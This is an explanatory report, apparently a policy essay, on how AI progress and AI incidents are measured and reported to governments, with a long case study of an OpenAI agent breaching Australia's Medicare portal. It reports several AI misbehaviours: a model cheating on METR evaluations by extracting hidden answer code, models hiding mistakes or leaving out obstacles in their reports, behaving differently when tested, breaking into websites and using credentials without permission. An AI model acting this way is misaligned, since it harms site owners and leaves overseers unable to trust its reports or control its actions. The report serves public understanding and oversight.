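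Equal distances on the chart don't represent equal advances, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, fell in the easy range, so the chart probably makes that advance look too large compared with later ones.

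#### What happened to the caveats

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the chart, acknowledged that models couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant and that it was unclear what their rapid improvement meant for the real world.

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article by Grace Huckins that called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx of METR told her that people were "reading too much into the graph", as Thompson recounts. That same month, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. But if success falls with task length as steeply as in the Mythos example, doubling a model's horizon raises its chance of success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to about 64%. This is a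 real improvement, but few people would call it twice as good. The amount of work AI can take over doesn't necessarily double either, since the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares the chart to a Rorschach test. Optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon match skilled people, while others cite it as evidence that catastrophe is near. Some executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it. The chart doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe or the number of jobs AI could replace.

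Critics also object to METR's choice of headline figure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus considers a 50% success rate a low bar and stresses that the tasks are limited to software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in METR's original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the longer tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result. Those models are now long out of date, but he is right that a different headline would have left a very different impression. It would have changed people's idea of what AI could do more than their idea of how fast it was improving, because METR's paper also found that models were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. Witkin's broader claim, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing, goes too far.

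#### One model with three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

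| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how researchers count cheating. If a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 50% when researchers exclude the tasks it cheated on, and 70% when cheating counts as success.

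The usual rule makes the most sense for customers, who want working software rather than code that passes the test by cheating. But 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, conveyed the main finding without giving a number.

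### Forecasts

Others can check a forecast later if it includes a date and a probability, but many public forecasts lack one or both. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who saw a "reasonable chance" of an AI disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. One reader might take "reasonable chance" to mean 5% and another 40%. The article notes that his view was an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most of whom expect those risks to be years away.

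Forecasters may also be predicting different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An AI that can do every task people do on computers would be a separate milestone. If a headline uses "superintelligence" for both, two forecasters can seem to disagree when they don't.

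Long-range forecasts can depend heavily on an assumption that most readers never see. METR's January note gives an example from the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The model has a setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. Changing that setting alone can move the forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

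A simple calculation shows why this setting matters so much. Twelve doublings would take the horizon from one working week to about 80 years of work. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total in months is:

4 × (1 − r^12) / (1 − r)

If every doubling takes four months, this comes to four years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), it comes to about two years and five months, and if each takes 10% longer (r = 1.1), just over seven years. A handful of recent measurements, each uncertain by a factor of two or more, aren't enough to tell which is right. It is also unclear what an 80-year horizon would mean, since METR's tasks don't involve working with other people and nearly all projects that long do.

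### System cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. It is often the only detailed public account of a model's dangerous capabilities at launch.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes how OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it was the first model rated "High" for self-improvement that it had released outside the company. A non-specialist could easily miss that "High" is the lower of the two levels. OpenAI also wrote the thresholds and decided which ones the model had met. Other developers have their own thresholds, so similar labels from two companies don't necessarily describe equally dangerous models.

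Some of the most useful disclosures are unflattering. OpenAI reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, which matters to anyone who relies on those descriptions. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes the other safety results harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Readers can't tell how much this affects the results without access to the model and OpenAI's records.

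OpenAI's announcement that these were its most capable models yet for cybersecurity is both a warning and a selling point. A bank might read it as a reason to strengthen its defences or to buy the models.

### Disclosure or marketing?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

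Sceptics can fairly cite GPT-2 as a warning that didn't come true. But OpenAI had presented delaying the model's full release as a precaution under uncertainty, and the lack of harm afterwards doesn't prove there was no danger. The episode is also a weak test of OpenAI's sincerity, because the company had no commercial language model to sell at the time and so gave up little by withholding GPT-2.

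By 2026, much more money was at stake. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April because of the model's hacking abilities, and in September its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Meanwhile, the company was preparing to go public. A warning that a product could overpower humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily good. Axios observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

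#### Costly acts

Defenders of the companies reply that sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements. A reader might think a company is equally likely to be sincerely worried or just seeking publicity. If 90% of worried companies would issue a public warning, but so would 60% of publicity-seekers, a warning should raise her estimate that the company is worried from 50% to only 60%. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence because it sacrifices revenue. If 30% of worried companies would do it but only 5% of publicity-seekers would, her estimate should rise from 50% to 86%.

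These percentages are invented, and real decisions are harder to interpret. A company might shelve a model because it is expensive to run or no better than a rival's. Limiting a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can reduce risk, but it can also bring in revenue and favorable press coverage. Even a large sacrifice shows only that a company believes its own warning, which could still be wrong.

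#### What insiders can see

Developers have evidence that nobody else has, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss all their warnings as marketing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The company's unreleased models made it much harder to deny that progress was speeding up. Anthropic had estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times in an earlier system card. According to Infobae, METR's estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

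Outside evaluators can check evidence that a company can't publish. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Without METR's assessment, news coverage could easily have led with the 12-fold figure.

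But METR depends on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before METR could publish it. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. During the Anthropic project, the company offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that someone in that position would have to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them.

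Mowshowitz asks why so many people needed METR's report before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One good reason is that METR doesn't sell AI models. Mowshowitz also says METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were biased towards finding it. The finding is therefore more credible than a company statement, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

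### What experts disagree about

Many AI experts disagree mainly about what will happen next, though news reports often divide them into the alarmed and the sceptical, which can suggest that they disagree about whether AI works. Mother Jones describes critics who take AI's present abilities and risks seriously but doubt that AI will speed up its own development until it escapes human control. They point out that recent progress relied on enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and that better AI researchers may not be enough to produce a runaway process.

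More data can settle many disagreements about current AI progress. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace, while OpenAI found only a small increase in its own on a similar measure. OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, while Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different companies. Results also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly covered programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, for which it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

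Disagreements about the future are harder to settle because the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet. Two people can accept every current measurement and still disagree about whether AI will run short of computing power, or whether its weakness at tasks that need judgement will last. Counting the experts on each side doesn't help much. Mother Jones calls the groups most worried about extreme risks a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has issued similar warnings. Several alarmed statements in the same fortnight may come from people who talk to one another and are reacting to the same report, in which case the statements provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

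#### Stating agreement and uncertainty together

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is meant to give policymakers one account of what experts know and where they disagree. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

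A non-specialist can learn a lot from the report. The words "reliably", "some" and "programming" keep most of the conditions that Coast FM left out, and the range of futures shows that neither a plateau nor an explosion in AI progress is a fringe idea. The report is less helpful to someone who needs to know which future to prepare for, because a minister could quote it to justify either doing nothing or seeking emergency powers.

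Consensus also takes time. By May 2026, METR had put Mythos's 80% horizon at just over three hours, about six times the half-hour in the report, so anyone reading the report that summer would have got a carefully worded but badly outdated idea of the best models. The report also isn't fully independent of METR's chart, which Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes as one of the report's key references.

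### Does telling people change their minds?

Clearer communication may have less effect than experts hope. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang describe a survey experiment with about 2,400 US adults in March 2024. Participants read that experts expected AI to transform society by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. But the dates did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses, or how much they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

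Warnings about danger can more clearly raise concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

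The two studies suggest that it is easier to change how worried people are than when they expect AI to affect their lives. They used different materials and questions, so the contrast is tentative, and neither shows that a change in concern lasts. They also tested responses to dates and headlines, not to measured trends. The coronavirus experiments did explain a trend, and participants' estimates improved, but participants could also see the effects of the virus around them. Someone who reads that AI will transform society by 2026 has to take an expert's word for it, and may reasonably wait to see it happen.

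## How warnings about AI capabilities reach governments

Governments can follow AI progress through the same charts, system cards and news stories as everyone else. But some of the most important evidence, such as what an unreleased model did during training, exists only inside the company that built it. Officials learn of it if they test the model themselves, if the law requires the company to report it, or if executives, employees or journalists pass it on. In 2026, some of these warnings took months to reach officials.

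In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) got into non-public files on an Australian government website on 19 June 2026 while researching medical spending. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. The government learned of the breach only in September. In November it gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline.

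### Testing by public institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Developers give the institute access, and its staff run their own tests. No British law requires developers to take part or sets a deadline for giving access. A company can therefore prevent an unwelcome finding by refusing access or granting it too late for thorough testing.

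In April 2026, the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result didn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Still, a minister could rely on this finding more than on Anthropic's own announcement, because the testers worked for the government and could explain what the result meant.

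An institute can test only the models it receives. The agent in the Medicare case ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It also lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Even a rule requiring institutes to test every model before release would not have covered this model.

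### Reports that the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, or soon will.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models, with key definitions close to California's |
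| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

In California's 24-hour cases, the developer must tell whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

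#### What counts as an incident

The deadlines matter less than the definition of a reportable incident. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
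- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

On a plain reading, the Medicare breach fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the agent got around the website's protections but, as far as OpenAI has said, not the company's own monitoring. A developer could fully comply with SB 53 without reporting a similar breach.

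New York's law sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's but doesn't appear to cover more incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. The definition of a critical safety incident in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* also closely matches California's. From January, New York should therefore receive reports of the same rare events as California, but sooner.

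The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But these duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so it is debatable whether they cover an experimental model that never leaves the company.

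#### Who finds out

Under all three laws, developers report to the authority that regulates them, which may not be part of the government affected. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. SB 53 lets state officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

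Californians wouldn't have seen the report either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it may also keep other potential victims from learning what to look for.

Penalties are modest. California can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $65 billion by September, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

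A federal law could eventually replace some of these separate reports. California can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and New York has a similar option, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

#### Australia's plans

Australia may add a fourth law. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. One was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That is weaker than what Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, which was that companies would have to report hacks. The review set no rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed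 out, and the government's AI safety bill isn't due until 2027.

Under Australia's plan, companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is promising because, without such protection, a company that reports an incident gives the government evidence against itself, while one that keeps quiet may never face any consequences.

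### Published documents and private briefings

SB 53 also made system cards, which had been customary, a legal requirement. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. A government gets a warning from a system card only if an official reads it and understands what has changed since the last one.

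Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to an early warning about unreleased models. But only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and a capability can change a good deal in three months.

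Private briefings can be much faster, but no law specifies what a company must disclose in them. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September but received no warning of the breach, which OpenAI formally reported about a week later. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but Altman may not have known about it, since the team was reviewing a huge number of agent runs at the time.

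### Employees and journalists

Employees can pass on a warning that their company withholds. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response.

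SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice something strange in a training run might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could protect her if she reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or foreign governments among those a covered employee can report to.

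Even so, employees talked to journalists in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this denial did not cover the claim about executives.

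OpenAI accepted that it needed to disclose more. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is model behaviour that developers or users did not intend. It then published its own rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag an incident for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12.

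OpenAI's new rules set no deadline for complex cases, which include incidents where it may have to notify someone outside the company. Another Medicare breach would probably be one of these. The rules therefore commit OpenAI to act quickly mainly in the cases where speed matters least to a government. They are also about publishing incidents. OpenAI was still working on ways to report them to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

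### How long warnings took in 2026

A warning can be delayed at three stages, for different reasons. How long an incident goes undiscovered depends on how well the developer monitors its models. How long the developer then takes to notify officials depends mostly on what it decides to do. Finally, officials have to recognise what they have received. In the table below, blank cells mark unknown dates, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

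| Incident | When it happened | Developer's discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July by Hugging Face, then by OpenAI between 20 and 23 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | | | 30 July |
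| Google incident | May | | | September |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | | | By 7 September |
| OpenAI model uses an access key without permission | | 25 May | | 16 September |
| OpenAI models hide mistakes from users | | 9 July | | 16 September |
| OpenAI model adds unrelated instructions to its summaries | | 9 August | | 16 September |

The discovery dates in the last three rows come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI published all three incidents on the same day, 114, 69 and 38 days after they were discovered, so the shorter delays for later discoveries don't show that it was getting faster.

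Only the Medicare row is complete, so the table has too little data to give an average for notice to governments. Some of the blanks may be incidents that governments were promptly told about in private. Others may be incidents that no government heard about until the press did.

The Hugging Face attack is the only case that was disclosed before the developer discovered its own role. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this within three days, judging by The National (2026), which wrote on 23 July that the announcement had made headlines earlier that week. OpenAI also spoke publicly about the German wiki case once outsiders knew about it. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that companies disclose incidents faster when outsiders already know about them. If so, a government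 that relies on voluntary notice would hear last about the incidents that only the developer has noticed.

#### The 84 days

OpenAI's email arrived just under 83 days after the breach. The agent got in at around 4 or 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, and the email came at 2.42am on 10 September. Australian officials and journalists often date the breach to 18 June, which was the date in America, and counting from then gives 84 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the 18 June date in New York.

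Ninety-seven days passed between the breach and the public announcement, which SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried on the morning of 24 September in Australia. For up to 54 of those days, nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before the government did, and the government knew for 14 days before the public did.

### Where the Australian warning got stuck

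A warning can fail because nobody detects the signal, because whoever detects it doesn't pass it on, or because it reaches people who can't tell what it means. All three failures happened in the Medicare case.

OpenAI missed the breach when it happened and found it only because the Hugging Face attack led the company to review billions of agent runs from earlier training and testing. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, hadn't noticed the breach either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Reporting laws can't fix such failures, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

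Other incidents may have gone unnoticed for longer. In one that OpenAI published in September, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it. The Indian Express dates this incident to October 2025. Financial Express describes what seems to be the same incident and dates its discovery to 25 May 2026. If the two reports describe the same incident, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it.

The second failure was that OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before telling Australia. It then emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia saw the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later.

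The third failure was in how the agency assessed and reported the incident, since it handled the technical problem competently. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. But they rated the incident's impact "low", and a briefing for the minister on 18 September said it had no regulatory implications. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, after a member of the minister's staff asked whether the institute was involved. The prime minister's office heard about the incident the same day.

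Four days later, Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Both reactions were reasonable. The agent had taken little of value, so the impact on the agency was low. But an AI system had broken into a government website without being told to, while working on an ordinary research question. Although the agency had a procedure for measuring the damage from a breach, it apparently had none for recognising what this one revealed about AI.

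Warnings under the new state laws could also reach officials who lack the expertise to assess them. Reports under California's SB 53 go to an office best known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. The law requires the office to review them but not to have staff who can judge, for example, whether a model's deception of its developer was serious. New York is creating a dedicated office, though inside a department that mainly regulates banks and insurers.

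### Should developers wait for the facts?

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. There is a good argument for some delay, since most alarms may be false. Suppose a company uses software to search a million agent runs, 100 of which involved a real intrusion. If the software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, it will produce 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If the company forwarded them all, fewer than one in a hundred would be real, and governments would soon stop reading them.

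That justifies checking an alarm before passing it on, but not waiting until the investigation is finished. SB 53 requires only four things in a report: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can send corrections later. OpenAI could probably have written a report like this about the Medicare breach soon after it documented the incident.

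OpenAI's notice was also inaccurate, despite the extra weeks. Its email said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and the minister's briefing repeated this. Later that month, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. The mistake would have been easier to excuse in a quick first notice marked as provisional.

Security is a better reason to delay publication than to delay private notice. If a company publicly announces a weakness in a website before the owner has fixed it, criminals can exploit it, but a private warning lets the owner fix it. The Medicare portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the problem. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a weakness and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the real figure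 is many times longer, a month is a long time to leave the owner uninformed.

Governments have their own reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Officials had read about OpenAI's new disclosure rules and worried that the company might go public first. The portal had been offline for three days by then, which weakened the usual security argument for secrecy, although staff were still checking how much the agent had done.

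OpenAI has largely conceded the argument about private notice. Kwon said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" and should have used channels that reached more parts of government. He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Warnings that never arrived

The table includes only disclosed incidents, so it can't show how many warnings never reached a government. It also makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose developers discover 20 incidents on the same day and disclose half of them after 30 days and the other half after 300. An observer who looks after 100 days will see only the first ten, with an average delay of 30 days, while the average for all 20 is 165 days.

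The disclosed cases appear to be a small share of the total. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and the public knows the names of only a few. Its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites in Australia alone. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and had about 50 petabytes of data to search, so it may well find more cases.

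Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. This is reassuring only if its search was thorough. A company that searches less carefully will find fewer incidents, so the most diligent developer can look the most dangerous when developers are compared by the number of incidents they report.

Researchers could estimate the number of missed incidents by a method that biologists use to count animals. It needs two independent searches. If developers find 60 incidents in their own records, website owners find 20 in theirs, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

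60 × 20 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 68 incidents, so both searches would have missed about 32. The estimate will be too low if the same conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, which is likely. The second list is the bigger obstacle, because Services Australia did not know that anyone had broken in and so would have contributed nothing to it.

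## What decision-makers do with the warnings they receive

A government can receive an accurate, timely warning about AI and still do nothing. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute tells a minister that a new model can complete a simulated attack on a company network. She might never read the report (attention), or read it and not realise that the simulated network had no defenders (understanding). She might suspect exaggeration (belief), decide that hospital waiting lists matter more (priority), or find that no law lets her delay the model (authority). She might also face none of these obstacles and still never act (action).

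If each warning had an independent 80% chance of getting through each of these six stages, only about 26% of warnings would lead to action. In practice the stages aren't independent, since an official who trusts the source is more likely to read the report. A warning that leads to no action hasn't necessarily failed, because a minister may have good reasons to think that acting would do more harm than doing nothing.

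### Why governments miss or ignore warnings

Most research on warnings is about war and disaster. The classic study, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), is mainly about attention and understanding. On 3 December 1941, officials in Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes and secret documents. Three days later, the FBI saw staff at the Honolulu consulate burning papers. According to the Hoover Institution, Wohlstetter concluded that conflicting information, or "noise", had obscured such signals, and that false alarms had made officials less sensitive to warnings.

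The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed surprise partly on procrastination and on internal disagreements that drag decisions out, in a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He also thought people tend to wait until they are sure it is time to act, by which point it is usually too late.

*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats warning as a form of persuasion, and *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) develops the idea for armed conflict. If warning is persuasion, a correct report isn't enough. Recipients also have to trust the sender and accept that the problem is theirs to deal with. Trust is especially hard to establish with AI, because many of the warnings come from companies that sell AI.

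In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. These moments are short, and officials tend to choose proposals that already exist, so a warning can lead them to adopt a policy that someone drafted for another reason.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) studied threats that build up slowly, which they call creeping crises. These have no clear beginning or end, and an apparent peak may only foreshadow something worse. People can widely recognise such a threat as urgent and still not deal with it fully, so more publicity won't necessarily help. The concept fits gradual AI progress well, but analysts can usually identify a creeping crisis once the harm is plain, and people still disagree about how much harm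 AI will do. Calling AI progress a creeping crisis can easily assume an answer to that question.

### Why a missed warning looks clearer afterwards

Wohlstetter also cautioned against judging officials too harshly. In her book, excerpted on the UNC course page *INLS385-002 Spring 2021* (2021), she points out that relevant signals are much easier to tell from irrelevant ones after the event.

A warning sign can look much clearer after an attack than it did beforehand. Suppose, as an invented example, that one tense period in 100 ends in an attack, and that diplomats burn papers in 90% of the periods that end in an attack and 10% of those that end peacefully. After an attack, an investigator will usually find that diplomats had burned papers, and may call it an obvious sign. But in every 1,000 tense periods, officials would see papers burned in nine that ended in an attack and 99 that didn't,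 so the chance of an attack when they saw this sign was only about 8%.

An analyst who sees a warning sign can raise the alarm or wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice mathematically, using Pearl Harbor as its example. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond if the threat is real.

The same problem affects judgements about OpenAI's agents, which attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there was evidence the company had known its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and had let the evaluations continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that METR's independent assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

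METR noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. After the attack, this looks like a clear warning. To judge how clear it was in May, an investigator would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the boards, and how many other strange but harmless things its agents were doing at the time. The risk of hindsight bias doesn't excuse the company, but any judgement of it should depend on what its staff could have known then.

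### What legislators and officials know about AI

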